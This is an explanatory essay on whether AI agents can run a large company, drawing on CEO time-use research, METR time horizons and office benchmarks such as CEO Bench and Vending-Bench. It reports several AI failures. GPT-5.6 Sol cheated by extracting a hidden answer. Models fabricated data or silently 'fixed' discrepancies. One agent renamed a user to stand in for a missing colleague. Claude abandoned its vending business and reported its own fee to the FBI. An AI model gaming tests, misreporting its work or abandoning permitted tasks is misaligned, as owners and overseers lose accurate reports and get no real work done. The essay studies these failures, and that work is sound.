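# Can AI agents run a large company over years, as its top executives do? The evidence to late 2026

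## The claim, and what a company's top executives do

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal without a human directing each step. Agents already write software, answer customers and search the web. Some people in the technology industry claim that agents could also found and run a valuable company. No one yet knows whether they could do the work of a large company's top executives for years.

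A widely reported version of the claim comes from podcast host Lex Fridman's interview with Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. Fridman released it on 22 March 2026, according to TechSpot (2026). He asked Huang whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) was five, ten, fifteen or twenty years away. AGI is a loose term for AI that matches people across intellectual work, so Fridman offered his own test. According to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, the AI would have to be able to do Huang's job, meaning it could "start, grow, and run a successful technology company" worth more than a billion dollars. He said this would include innovating, finding customers, selling to them, and building a team of agents and humans.

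"I think it's now," Huang answered. "I think we've achieved AGI." Fridman asked whether an AI system could really run a company, and Huang called it possible, for a reason that takes much of the weight off the claim: "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever." He imagined an agent that makes a web service or a small app, which a few billion people use for 50 cents before it goes out of business. A little later he added a digital influencer and an app for feeding a virtual pet, the sort of thing that people use for "a couple of months and it kind of dies away". Then he set the limit: "the odds of 100,000 of those agents building NVIDIA is zero percent." (The transcript has "Claude" and "Open-Claude" for the software he had in mind. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Jensen Huang Says AGI is Here, and It Can Run Companies Too!* has "OpenClaw", an open-source agent platform, and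 that is probably what he said.)

The example passes Fridman's test only on a generous reading. A few billion payments of 50 cents add up to more than a billion dollars, but that is revenue, and a buyer who expected the app to fail within months would not pay a billion dollars for the company. The agent in the example also doesn't manage anybody.

On 6 September 2026, days after OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, Huang posted on X, "From ChatGPT to o1 to Astra in 4 years. AGI has arrived," as quoted in The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*. He neither repeated nor withdrew the limit in that post. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, noted that he did not mention the billion-dollar company. The analyst Gil Luria told her that until somebody sees such a business, "it's a hypothetical". TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived,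 again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that on an earnings call less than two weeks before the post, Huang had described AGI as a senseless milestone that AI had already reached for certain tasks.

He has reasons both to overstate and to understate what AI can do. Nvidia profits when people believe that AI can do more, as the critic Gary Marcus pointed out in September, but few chief executives would volunteer that software could replace them. His "zero percent" is an informed guess, not based on any measurement.

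### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The statement that AI can run a company covers at least three different claims:

1. An agent can launch something that earns money for a short time.
2. An agent can operate a small business steadily.
3. An agent can direct a large enterprise for years.

A brief success can be largely due to luck. Suppose that 100,000 agents launch one app each, and that each app has one chance in 100,000 of becoming a hit. The chance of at least one hit is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^100,000, or about 63%. The winning app would bring in real revenue, but the agent behind it would be no better than the other 99,999. So if one of the real attempts at agent-run start-ups produced a hit, it would prove that agents can build and release a product that people want, but it would be little evidence of good judgement.

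Running a small business steadily mostly requires reliability. The agent has to reorder stock, answer complaints and pay suppliers week after week, without making a mistake that ruins the business. If it has a 99% chance of avoiding such a mistake in any given week, it has a 59% chance of lasting a year and a 7% chance of lasting five. This calculation treats the weeks as independent and may be too pessimistic, since an agent can learn to avoid a danger it has met before. Even so, one successful month is weak evidence that an agent can run a business for ten years.

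Running a large company is different from running a shop. Nvidia took in $96.2 billion in a single quarter of 2026, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings* (2026), and Huang put its staff at 43,000. The top executives of such a company don't reorder stock. An agent that runs a shop well has shown that it can do tasks a chief executive delegates, which leaves the question of what work the chief executive keeps. Huang told Fridman that the tasks in a job and the purpose of the job are "related, not the same". Researchers have followed some chief executives around to find out how they spend their days.

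### What chief executives do with their time

Henry Mintzberg, a Canadian management scholar, observed five chief executives for a week each. In *The Nature of Managerial Work* (1973), he reported finding little of the calm planning that textbooks described. Half of the executives' activities lasted less than nine minutes, only a tenth lasted more than an hour, and talking took up 78% of their time. He sorted the work into ten roles. Three concern relations with people (figurehead, leader, liaison), three concern information (monitor, disseminator, spokesperson), and four concern decisions (entrepreneur, disturbance handler, resource allocator, negotiator). Five people are a very small sample, and the roles describe the work without showing what makes it succeed. Most tests of agents score decisions, which account for fewer than half of the roles.

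For *How CEOs Manage Time*, Michael Porter and Nitin Nohria (2018) of Harvard Business School had executive assistants log the time of 27 chief executives around the clock for 13 weeks each. Their companies had average annual revenue of $13.1 billion. On average, the executives worked 62.5 hours a week and spent 72% of that time in about 37 meetings. They spent 25% of their working time on reviews of business units and functions, 25% on people and relationships, 21% on strategy, and 16% on organisation and culture. Reacting to events as they came up took 36% of their time.

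In *CEO Behavior and Firm Performance*, Oriana Bandiera, Andrea Prat, Stephen Hansen and colleagues (2020) examined whether the way chief executives spend their time is related to how well their firms do. They collected diaries of a working week from 1,114 chief executives of manufacturing firms in six countries, and used a machine-learning algorithm to place each one on a scale between two types of behaviour. The scale runs from "managers", who tend to meet people individually, often from core functions such as production, to "leaders", who bring together senior people from several functions at once. A shift of one standard deviation towards the "leader" end was associated with about 7% higher sales, after accounting for the firm's labour and capital. The difference took about three years to appear after a new chief executive arrived. The estimates suggest that the weaker firms had the wrong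 type of chief executive for their circumstances, not that every firm needs a "leader", so an agent could not simply copy one style.

Huang would be far toward the "leader" end. He told Fridman that he has more than 60 direct reports, holds no one-on-one meetings with them, and presents each problem to the whole group so that an expert in power distribution can object to a cooling plan.

### How much of the result is theirs

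Statistical studies attribute a modest share of the variation in companies' results to their top executives, whereas newspapers tend to credit the chief executive with most of what a company achieves. *Leadership and Organizational Performance* (Stanley Lieberson and James O'Connor, 1972) divided the variation in the results of 167 large corporations over 20 years among the year, the industry, the company and the person in charge. The person accounted for 6.5% of the variation in sales, 7.5% in net income and 14.5% in profit margins. *Managing with Style* (Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar, 2003) tried to separate the person from the firm by following some 500 top managers who moved between companies. Including the managers' identities in the model raised the share of variation in return on assets that it explained by about five percentage points.

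Even these figures may overstate the executives' effect. Markus Fitza (2014) argued in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects* that this method cannot distinguish skill from a run of lucky years under one person. Timothy Quigley and Scott Graffin (2017) replied with a different statistical model and stated their result in the title, *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger than Chance*. Better evidence of cause comes from *Do CEOs Matter?* by Morten Bennedsen, Francisco Pérez-González and Daniel Wolfenzon (2020), which looked at Danish firms whose chief executives went into hospital. Profitability fell at those firms, but there was no similar effect when other senior executives went into hospital.

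So chief executives matter, and a few per cent of a very large company's results is a great deal of money. But their effect is hard to see in a single case. If a chief executive's ability accounts for 10% of the variation in results, ability and results have a correlation of about 0.32 (the square root of 0.1). If both also follow a bell curve, the better of two executives will get the better result only about 60% of the time. An agent that ran one real company for one year could appear very good or very bad for reasons that had little to do with its ability.

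Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, and Nvidia's shares fell more than 14% early that day before recovering part of the loss, as Observer reported. The Korea Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026) put the likely loss of market value at about $500 billion. These figures don't isolate Huang's value to the company, because he left during a scandal over his private life, with questions open about export controls and who would succeed him, and investors were reacting to all of this at once.

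### Six demands of the job

The studies and Huang's account suggest six demands that any replacement for a chief executive would have to meet. The work goes on for years, and each decision changes the value of the others. Feedback comes late or not at all, and markets and rivals change in the meantime. Most of the work is done through other people, and somebody has to answer for the outcome.

The most obvious of these is duration. Huang led Nvidia for 33 years, and in Bandiera and colleagues' data a new chief executive took about three years to make a visible difference. Both periods are far longer than the time horizons researchers usually use to measure agents. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate.

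Huang's story about CUDA shows how coupled decisions and delayed feedback make each other harder to handle. CUDA is software that lets programmers use a graphics chip for general computation, and it later became a foundation for deep learning. To get it to programmers, Nvidia built it into every GeForce, its chip for gamers, who had no use for it and would not pay extra. By Huang's account, this raised costs by 50% at a company with a gross margin of 35%. On a chip that sells for $100, the cost would rise from $65 to $97.50, leaving a gross profit of $2.50. The move made sense only in combination with others. Nvidia also had to win over developers at universities, persuade its board to accept the lost profit, and hope to sell the same technology later in workstations and supercomputers at a better margin. The company's market value fell from around $7 billion to about $1.5 billion, he recalled,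 and the bet took a decade to pay off.

Anyone who graded Nvidia's CUDA decision after a year would have judged it a failure. Its eventual success doesn't prove it was a good decision either, because we seldom hear from chief executives whose similar bets sank their companies, and nobody can rerun Nvidia's history without CUDA. So the feedback is hidden as well as late. An agent that learns from results would find this as hard as a human does, and perhaps harder if it had practised on problems with prompt, clear scores.

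Coupling also explains why at least one investor worried when Huang left. The Korea Times quoted Michael Feldman, a portfolio manager at ClearBridge Investments, as saying that Nvidia's technology plans were largely visible for years ahead and that the risk lay in execution, because Huang had been "the chief conductor of an extraordinarily complex system". This is an opinion about one company, but it fits the finding that bringing several functions together is associated with better results in some firms.

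The market also changes while the company learns. Customers, rivals or economic conditions shift, so a rule that worked last year may lose money this year. The technical term for this is non-stationarity. Rivals are the hardest part because they respond to what the company does. A price cut that wins customers on Monday may be worth nothing by Friday, once a competitor has matched it. Nvidia began with specialised graphics chips and gradually became a general computing company, and Huang described those two aims as being in tension throughout.

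Huang described two habits he uses to direct people. He deliberately keeps his strategies specific enough to act on but vague enough for 43,000 employees to improve on what he had imagined. He also starts persuading people long before he announces anything. Often he has already made up his mind, and he uses each new discovery or piece of outside news to shape what the board, managers and staff believe, so that when he announces the decision they wonder what took him so long. An agent may be able to direct copies of itself, which have no careers to protect, more easily than employees and board members, who have their own interests and can refuse or leave.

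Unlike the other demands of the job, having to answer for decisions can't be met by skill. "And just as I can be fired, the next CEO has to be hired," Huang said in an interview quoted in Business Today's *'I can be fired'*. Within weeks his board was meeting to consider removing him, and he resigned the next day. The threat of dismissal, lost pay or a lawsuit gives owners, employees and courts some influence over a chief executive. An agent has no salary, career or property to lose, so they have to hold a person accountable instead, either whoever deployed the agent or the board that let it decide.

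### How an agent works, and what it remembers

The other five demands do depend on what agents can do, and that depends partly on how people build them. The language model at the centre of an agent takes in text (and often images) and produces more text. On its own it can't place an order, and it has no record of what happened yesterday. The software around it, which engineers call the harness, supplies its tools, instructions and memory and decides what it sees at each step. Suppose that an agent runs an online shop that sells mugs. A short stretch of its work might go like this:

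1. The harness sends the model its instructions, a list of the tools it may use, and the news that four blue mugs remain in stock.
2. The model replies with a request to look up the supplier's price.
3. The harness carries out the request and adds the answer, $3 a mug, to the text.
4. The model reads the text again, now with the price in it, and asks to order 50 mugs.
5. The harness places the order, adds the confirmation, and sends everything back to the model for its next decision.

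Each pass through the loop makes the text longer, and a model can only take into account as much text as fits in its context window, which is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). When the window is nearly full, the harness can shorten or summarise the earlier text so the run can continue. This is called compaction, and it loses information. For example, the summary might say which supplier the agent restocks from but omit that delivery takes three weeks.

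Many harnesses therefore give the agent a memory file, where it writes notes to reread after the harness clears the agent's context. The notes help only if the agent writes down the right things and reads them in time. If it never noted the order for 50 mugs, it may see four on the shelf next week and order 50 more.

In the usual set-up, the model's parameters do not change during the run. Anything the agent has learned about this particular shop is stored in the context window, the memory file or records that it can look up. Two agents built on the same model can therefore perform quite differently under different harnesses, so a test score measures the model and the harness together.

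In Porter and Nohria's figures, meetings took up 72% of a chief executive's 62.5-hour week, or 45 hours. If people speak at 150 words a minute, that makes about 400,000 words a week. A context window of a million tokens holds roughly 750,000 words of English, so a verbatim record of the meetings alone would fill it in less than two weeks, leaving no room for a contract or a sales report. Bandiera and colleagues found that a new chief executive needed three years to make a difference, and over that time the record would grow to about 60 million words. An agent doing this job could work from only a small fraction of the record at any moment. Its harness and its own notes would determine which fraction, often before anyone knew what would matter.

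## How long and how reliably agents work on bounded tasks

Nobody has measured an agent over three years of work, the time a new chief executive needs to make a visible difference. The best-known measurements come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models, and become unreliable at about two working days. Forecasters extrapolate from them to predict when an agent will do a month's or a year's work unaided.

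### How METR computes a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, introduced the time horizon. METR times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as they attempt each task, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as a two-hour task. The agent attempts each task six times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and software scores the results.

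Agents usually succeed at the short tasks and fail at the long ones, so METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the curve uses the logarithm of the human time, which means that the step from one hour to two counts as much as the step from eight hours to sixteen. One way to write it is:

success = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs, T is the 50% horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals T, the formula gives a 50% chance of success. The 80% horizon is the shorter time at which the same curve gives 80%.

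An agent with a two-hour horizon has a roughly even chance of success across two-hour tasks as a group, but its chance on each task varies widely. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's first set of tasks. On the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

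The horizon also doesn't measure how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they finish, so an agent might complete a task that takes a person 16 hours in an afternoon. The human times also come from newcomers to the project, whom METR likens to new hires or freelancers. Someone who already knew the project would need less time.

### Where the measurements give out

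METR's estimates rose from about four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. But Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval for the last figure runs from 5 hours to 66. In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that "measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite". To find where an agent's success falls off, METR needs tasks that the agent fails, and it had nearly run out of them. Of the 228 tasks in the set that METR (2026) released in January, only 31 would take a person eight hours or more.

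The 80% horizon is much shorter. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam puts it at about 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. This figure is more useful for most business purposes, but even an 80% success rate would be poor for someone who signs contracts.

The human times for long tasks are also uncertain. When METR released the set, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons also depend on the choice of tasks. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses a different set of machine-learning problems, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 37.7 hours, about three times METR's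 figure.

In June METR (2026) estimated the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in three ways. Its standard method, which counts each attempt at cheating as a failure, gave 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40. Leaving out those attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

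METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol, in one task, extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any other public model METR had run on the same harness. Cheating makes the models' abilities harder to measure. It would also worry a company's owners, who judge their executives by sales and profit figures that a clever executive can distort.

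For later models, Naam cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd inferred this from Anthropic's internal index of model capability. The estimate is a projection from scores on other tests, so it doesn't make up for the shortage of long tasks.

### From two days to a year

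Going from 16 hours to a working year of about 2,000 hours is a 125-fold increase, or about seven doublings. How long that would take depends on which part of the trend one extends. METR's January figures give a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Others often round the recent doubling time to four months.

| Doubling time | Time for seven doublings | Date, counting from May 2026 |
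|---|---|---|
| 89 days | about 20 months | January 2028 |
| 4 months | 28 months | September 2028 |
| 196 days | about 45 months | February 2030 |

The starting point is uncertain, but an error of a factor of 2.3 is only 1.2 doublings, which would shift the dates by about three and a half to eight months. Going from one year of work to three adds another 1.6 doublings, or five to ten months. Such a short gap is plausible, since a person who can do a job for a year can usually do it for three.

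METR defends the exponential trend by arguing that it fits the data to March 2025 much better than a straight line and that growth has shown no sign of slowing. Both points concern the kinds of task METR has measured. Deciding what would count as a 2,000-hour task is a harder problem. METR counts work as a long task only if nobody could easily split it into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour maths problems therefore count as one-hour tasks, while a debugging job in which each repair exposes another fault counts as a long one.

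By this definition, a company's work in a year includes both short and long tasks. Paying 2,000 invoices is a short task repeated, while Nvidia's bet on CUDA was a very long task because its parts made sense only together. A horizon of 2,000 hours would be more than the invoices require but might be too short for the CUDA bet.

Measuring such a horizon would also be difficult. At $100 an hour, paying one person to attempt a 2,000-hour task would cost $200,000, and METR would need several people on each of many tasks. After a few months, none of them would still be new to the task.

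METR's tasks also differ from an executive's work in ways that Kwa and colleagues listed themselves and Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*. Software scores every task, no task involves other agents, few make the agent economise on a limited resource, and very few penalise a mistake. Witkin concludes that the results are almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That goes too far, because plenty of knowledge workers write software to a specification. But a chief executive works through other people, spends limited money and faces consequences for mistakes, so Witkin's objection is a good one against the larger claim about companies.

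Some evidence suggests that the results carry over poorly even to real software work. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. Naam calculates from the laboratories' own data that agents reach 80% success on real tasks of only about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The success rate falls slowly on longer tasks, however. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

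### How errors add up

A simple model makes long tasks look hopeless. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of failing in every hour of work, and that a single failure ruins the task. Its chance of success then halves with every T hours:

success = 2^(−t/T)

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed this model for METR's data in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), by analogy with radioactive decay. With a 50% horizon (T) of 16 hours, the agent has an 18% chance of getting through a 40-hour week and about a 6 in 10^76 chance, or 2^(−250), of getting through 4,000 hours, which is two working years. For a 90% chance of getting through two years, T would have to be about 26,000 hours, or 13 working years.

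These numbers depend on the shape of the curve far beyond any task that METR has tested, and METR's own logistic curve has a different shape. If the horizon is 16 hours at 50% and 4 hours at 80%, the logistic curve gives a success rate of 1/(1 + t/16) for a task of t hours. The two models are close for a four-hour task, where the logistic curve gives 80% and the constant failure rate gives 84%. For 4,000 hours, the logistic curve gives 1 in 251, or 0.4%. (With an 80% horizon of 3 hours instead of 4, it gives about 1%.) That is still a poor chance, but it is roughly 10^73 times the other estimate, and we can't determine from measurements at 16 hours which is more accurate.

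GPT-5's results suggest one reason why assuming a constant failure rate is too pessimistic. On tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 succeeded reliably on a third and almost always failed on another third. If every hour of every task carried the same risk of failure, its results would have been mixed on nearly all of them. Some long tasks are easy for a given agent, so the average success rate falls more slowly with task length than a constant rate predicts.

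The assumption that one failure ruins everything is even less realistic for a company. Firms send wrong invoices, hire the wrong people and launch products that nobody buys, and most are still in business the next year. In the constant-rate model with T at 16 hours, an error occurs about once every 23 hours, or about 173 times in 4,000 hours. The company's survival depends on how many of these errors are fatal, meaning that they sink the company before anyone corrects them.

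| Share of errors that are fatal | Chance of surviving 4,000 hours |
|---|---|
| 100% | about 6 in 10^76 |
| 10% | about 1 in 34 million |
| 1% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 84% |

The answer therefore ranges from impossible to likely depending on how many errors are corrected in time, which time horizons don't measure. That depends as much on the company as on the agent. A shop that sells mugs at the wrong price will find out from a customer or from its takings, and a firm can require a second signature on large payments. Strategic errors are harder to correct in time because their results come late, and a second agent built on the same model may miss the same errors as the first. Survival is also a low standard, since a company could survive 173 uncorrected errors and be worth half as much at the end.

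*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, by Akshit Sinha, Arvindh Arun, Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2025), begins by calculating how errors accumulate over many steps. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has an even chance of completing 69 in a row, and one that gets 99.9% right has an even chance of completing 693. This improvement of less than one percentage point would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it lets an agent complete a task ten times as long with the same chance of success.

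They then removed the need for planning and outside knowledge, so that only the task's length made it difficult. They gave the model a dictionary that paired words with numbers, and in each turn they named some of the words. The model had to look up the numbers and add them to a running total. Accuracy per turn still fell as the turns went by. To find out why, the researchers altered the record of the model's earlier turns so that it contained more or fewer mistakes. Models made more errors when the record contained more, and larger models were no less prone to this.

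Assuming a constant failure rate would be too optimistic for such models, since each mistake makes the next more likely. But the researchers found that models which reason at length before answering largely avoided this effect, and that GPT-5, when reasoning this way, could carry out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn. Most current agents use models of this kind. Kwa and colleagues attributed much of the growth in time horizons to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes. An agent running a company would still have to notice its mistakes, and a wrong entry in its memory file would look just like a correct one when the agent reread it.

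### Tests of office work

METR's tasks are mostly technical, but several groups have built tests from ordinary office work. An early one, *TheAgentCompany* (December 2024), by Frank Xu, Yufan Song, Boxuan Li and colleagues, simulates a software company with its own chat system, file store and project tracker. Other language models play the staff. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 24% of the 175 tasks, which covered areas such as programming, finance and human resources. One agent could not find the colleague it was supposed to ask, so it gave another user that colleague's name. The score is now out of date, but few later tests of office work require the agent to get information from colleagues.

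Two tests from the autumn of 2025 gave very different results. For *GDPval*, Tejal Patwardhan, Rachel Dias, Elizabeth Proehl and colleagues at OpenAI collected tasks from experienced professionals in 44 occupations, including general and operations managers. A task took a professional about seven hours on average and typically produced a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. Other professionals compared the models' work with the human professionals' work without knowing which was which. They rated Claude Opus 4.1's work at least as good as the human's in 47.6% of cases, and by December OpenAI had reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2.

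For the *Remote Labor Index*, Mantas Mazeika, Alice Gatti, Cristina Menghini and colleagues gave agents 240 projects that freelancers had already done for pay, such as animations, architectural drawings and video games. Each project had taken the freelancer 29 hours on average. Reviewers judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work in place of the freelancer's, and the best agent met that standard on six projects (2.5%). Many of the rejected submissions were incomplete or had files that would not open.

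Much of the gap probably comes from the kind of product. In 2025, language models were already good at text and spreadsheets but poor at video and three-dimensional design. Executives mostly use text and spreadsheets, so GDPval is closer to their work in this respect. But it gives the agent the relevant files and a clear request. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the instructions so that it had to work out more of the context. Experts who graded the severity of GPT-5's failures for the study called about 3% of them catastrophic, a category that includes advice to commit fraud. In the table of fatal errors above, a rate of 3% would leave a company with less than a 1% chance of surviving two years. The comparison is loose, because a catastrophic answer does harm only if somebody acts on it.

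Snorkel AI's more recent *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* describes 122 public tasks across a wide range of professional work, 19 of them in business and finance. One task is to turn a company's annual report into a structured set of figures, and another is to find out why a payment system is failing. Software checks each result against a hidden reference answer. As of late November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 45.9% of tasks fully completed. Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi 3.1 Pro tied for second place with 43.4%, and GPT-6 Astra completed 42.6%. The lead of three or four tasks is too small to show that one model is better than another. With partial credit, Gemini 4 Carbon's average score was 77.4%, so it had often done much of the work on tasks it failed.

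That difference matters in an office. 77% may be a great help if a colleague checks and finishes the work, but otherwise the business has a defective product more than half the time. Snorkel AI also lists results from MBABench 2.0, a test in which agents build financial models in spreadsheets. These results again depended heavily on the harness. GPT-6 Astra passed 15.8% of the 101 tasks in Codex, OpenAI's harness for programmers, and 7.9% in ChatGPT.

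In September 2026 Turing, a company that sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, introduced a test called CEO Bench. (Researchers at Princeton have a different test called CEO-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated start-up.) Turing's experts wrote a financial year of records for Cirrus Sleep, an imaginary mattress-and-sleep brand. The more than 1,100 files include accounts, contracts, payroll, board papers and staff messages. Weichsel (2026) explains in *Introducing CEO Bench* that the experts made some records conflict on purpose, as records do in real companies. For example, the accounts and the online shop may show different numbers of orders, and the agent has to know which to use for each task.

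Turing published scores for six models on 40 tasks in finance and operations, with one run per model on each task. The best model, GPT-5.6 Terra, averaged 41.3 out of 100 on experts' marking schemes, and the weakest averaged 22.9. Of the 240 runs, 96 scored below 25. The same model could score 83.3 on one task and zero on another, and a manager would have had no obvious way to predict the result.

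The mistakes Weichsel describes are more informative than the averages. One model had no monthly customer figures, so it invented a smooth series that added up to the correct annual total. Anyone who checked only the total would have approved it. Without saying so, others mixed figures from the accounts with figures from the online shop, or "fixed" a discrepancy they should have reported. Weichsel notes that a busy executive might accept such work. A company is least likely to correct errors of this sort, and if the executive is also an agent, there may be nobody to find them.

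Turing has a commercial interest in a test that current models fail, and Weichsel runs the project that produced it. With one run per task, luck may account for some of the spread. The Claude and Gemini models are also older than those at the top of Snorkel AI's table. More importantly, the results cover less than the test's name implies, because the 40 tasks are department-level work that a finance manager would hand to an analyst. Turing has catalogued more than 70 executive tasks but had not published scores for them when it introduced the test.

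### A given goal and a finished deliverable

In all of these tests, somebody else decides what needs doing. The agent produces a file, a number or a working program, and a person or a piece of software compares it with a standard set beforehand. At Nvidia, such a task might have been to calculate how CUDA would affect the profit on each GeForce chip. A current agent could probably do that well, and it would have correctly reported that the profit would nearly vanish. Huang went ahead anyway to pursue a market that did not yet exist, and nobody could have written a standard at the time for judging whether he was right.

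Even a very capable model can have trouble working out what a person wants. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to tell what the user meant it to do. This is one reviewer's impression, though he says most of the feedback he saw was also negative.

METR has begun to test models on more open-ended work, where they have to make more of the choices themselves. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), its November update, adds longer tasks of this kind. In one, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers to judge. Doing this well requires deciding what is worth measuring, which is a small version of choosing a goal. METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful, according to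 a second-hand account in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, although they continued to improve on tasks with checkable answers. Research design and philosophy are very different from business strategy, but all three lack answers that can be easily checked.

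## A simulated vending business run for a year

A company simulation leaves more of the choices to the agent. The agent decides what to buy, what to charge and when to act in a software model of a business and its market, and its score is the money it makes. One of the best known is Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a single vending machine. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that has also put agents in charge of real machines, built it to test whether agents stay coherent over a long run, and so kept each task simple. Vending-Bench bears most directly on the claim that an agent can run a small business steadily.

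### How the first version worked

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave the agent $500 and a vending machine with 12 slots, half for small items and half for large ones. The agent paid a daily fee of $2 to operate the machine. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The agent could send and read email, search the web, and check its balance and what it had in storage. It instructed a second agent, which stood in for a human worker, to do physical work such as filling the machine, changing the prices and collecting the cash.

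Each action used up between five minutes and five hours of simulated time. The agent could also skip to the next morning, when it received a list of the day's sales and any new email. Getting a product into the machine took several steps:

1. The agent searches the web for products that sell well in vending machines and for wholesalers near its address.
2. It emails a wholesaler. If the address belongs to a real company, the simulation looks up that company on the web, and a language model (GPT-4o) writes a realistic reply that arrives the next day.
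3. The agent sends an order with the quantities, a delivery address and an account number for the wholesaler to charge.
4. The goods reach the storage room a few days later, and an email tells the agent that they are there.
5. The agent tells its helper to put them in the machine.

A formula decides what customers buy. For each product, GPT-4o sets a reference price, the normal daily sales at that price, and an elasticity, which measures how strongly sales respond to the price. One way to write the calculation is:

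sales = normal sales × (1 − e × (p − r)/r) × season × weather × variety

Here p is the agent's price, r is the reference price and e is the elasticity. The season factor depends on the month and the day of the week, and the variety factor can cut sales by up to half if the machine offers too many products. The simulation then adds random noise and caps sales at the machine's stock. Suppose a drink sells ten cans a day at its reference price of $2 and has an elasticity of 1.5. If the agent charges $2.40, which is 20% more, sales fall by 30% to seven cans. With a wholesale price of $1, daily profit falls only from $10 to $9.80.

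The score was the agent's net worth at the end of the run, counting its cash (including any still in the machine) and its unsold stock at the wholesale price. The agent saw only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, so Backlund and Petersson gave it a scratchpad and two databases for notes. They ran each model five times. A typical run took 5 to 10 hours of real time and used about 25 million tokens.

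### Runs that fell apart

The results are now history, since every model in the study is at least a year and a half old. This table shows some of them:

| Player | Average net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| One human | $844 | (a single run) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet more than quadrupled its money on average, but in its worst run it sold nothing. In its best run it tracked daily sales of each product and worked out that weekends were busier, which the human never noticed. Even then, it kept ordering new stock when it could have refilled the machine from storage. Four of the nine models finished, on average, with less than the $500 they started with.

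The human comparison rests on only one person, who had no experience of the task and got through 67 simulated days in five hours of play. o3-mini's runs averaged somewhat over 100 days, which gave it more time to earn. The person gained about $5 per simulated day and o3-mini about $4.

Most of the breakdowns started when the agent assumed too early that an order had arrived. When it placed an order, it received an email with an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date it told its helper to fill the machine, but the goods often didn't arrive until later in the day, so the helper reported an error. Instead of checking again in the afternoon, as a person would have, many of the agents treated the error as a crisis and tried to solve a problem that didn't exist.

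The most famous case is Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days. The agent failed to stock the machine and wrongly concluded that the business would fail after ten days without sales. It emailed an imaginary executive team, then declared the business closed. When its account was still charged the $2 fee, it reported an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime" to the FBI. It answered each reminder to carry on by saying that the business was dead and the matter now belonged to law enforcement. It calculated that it had lost $24 and had $476 left.

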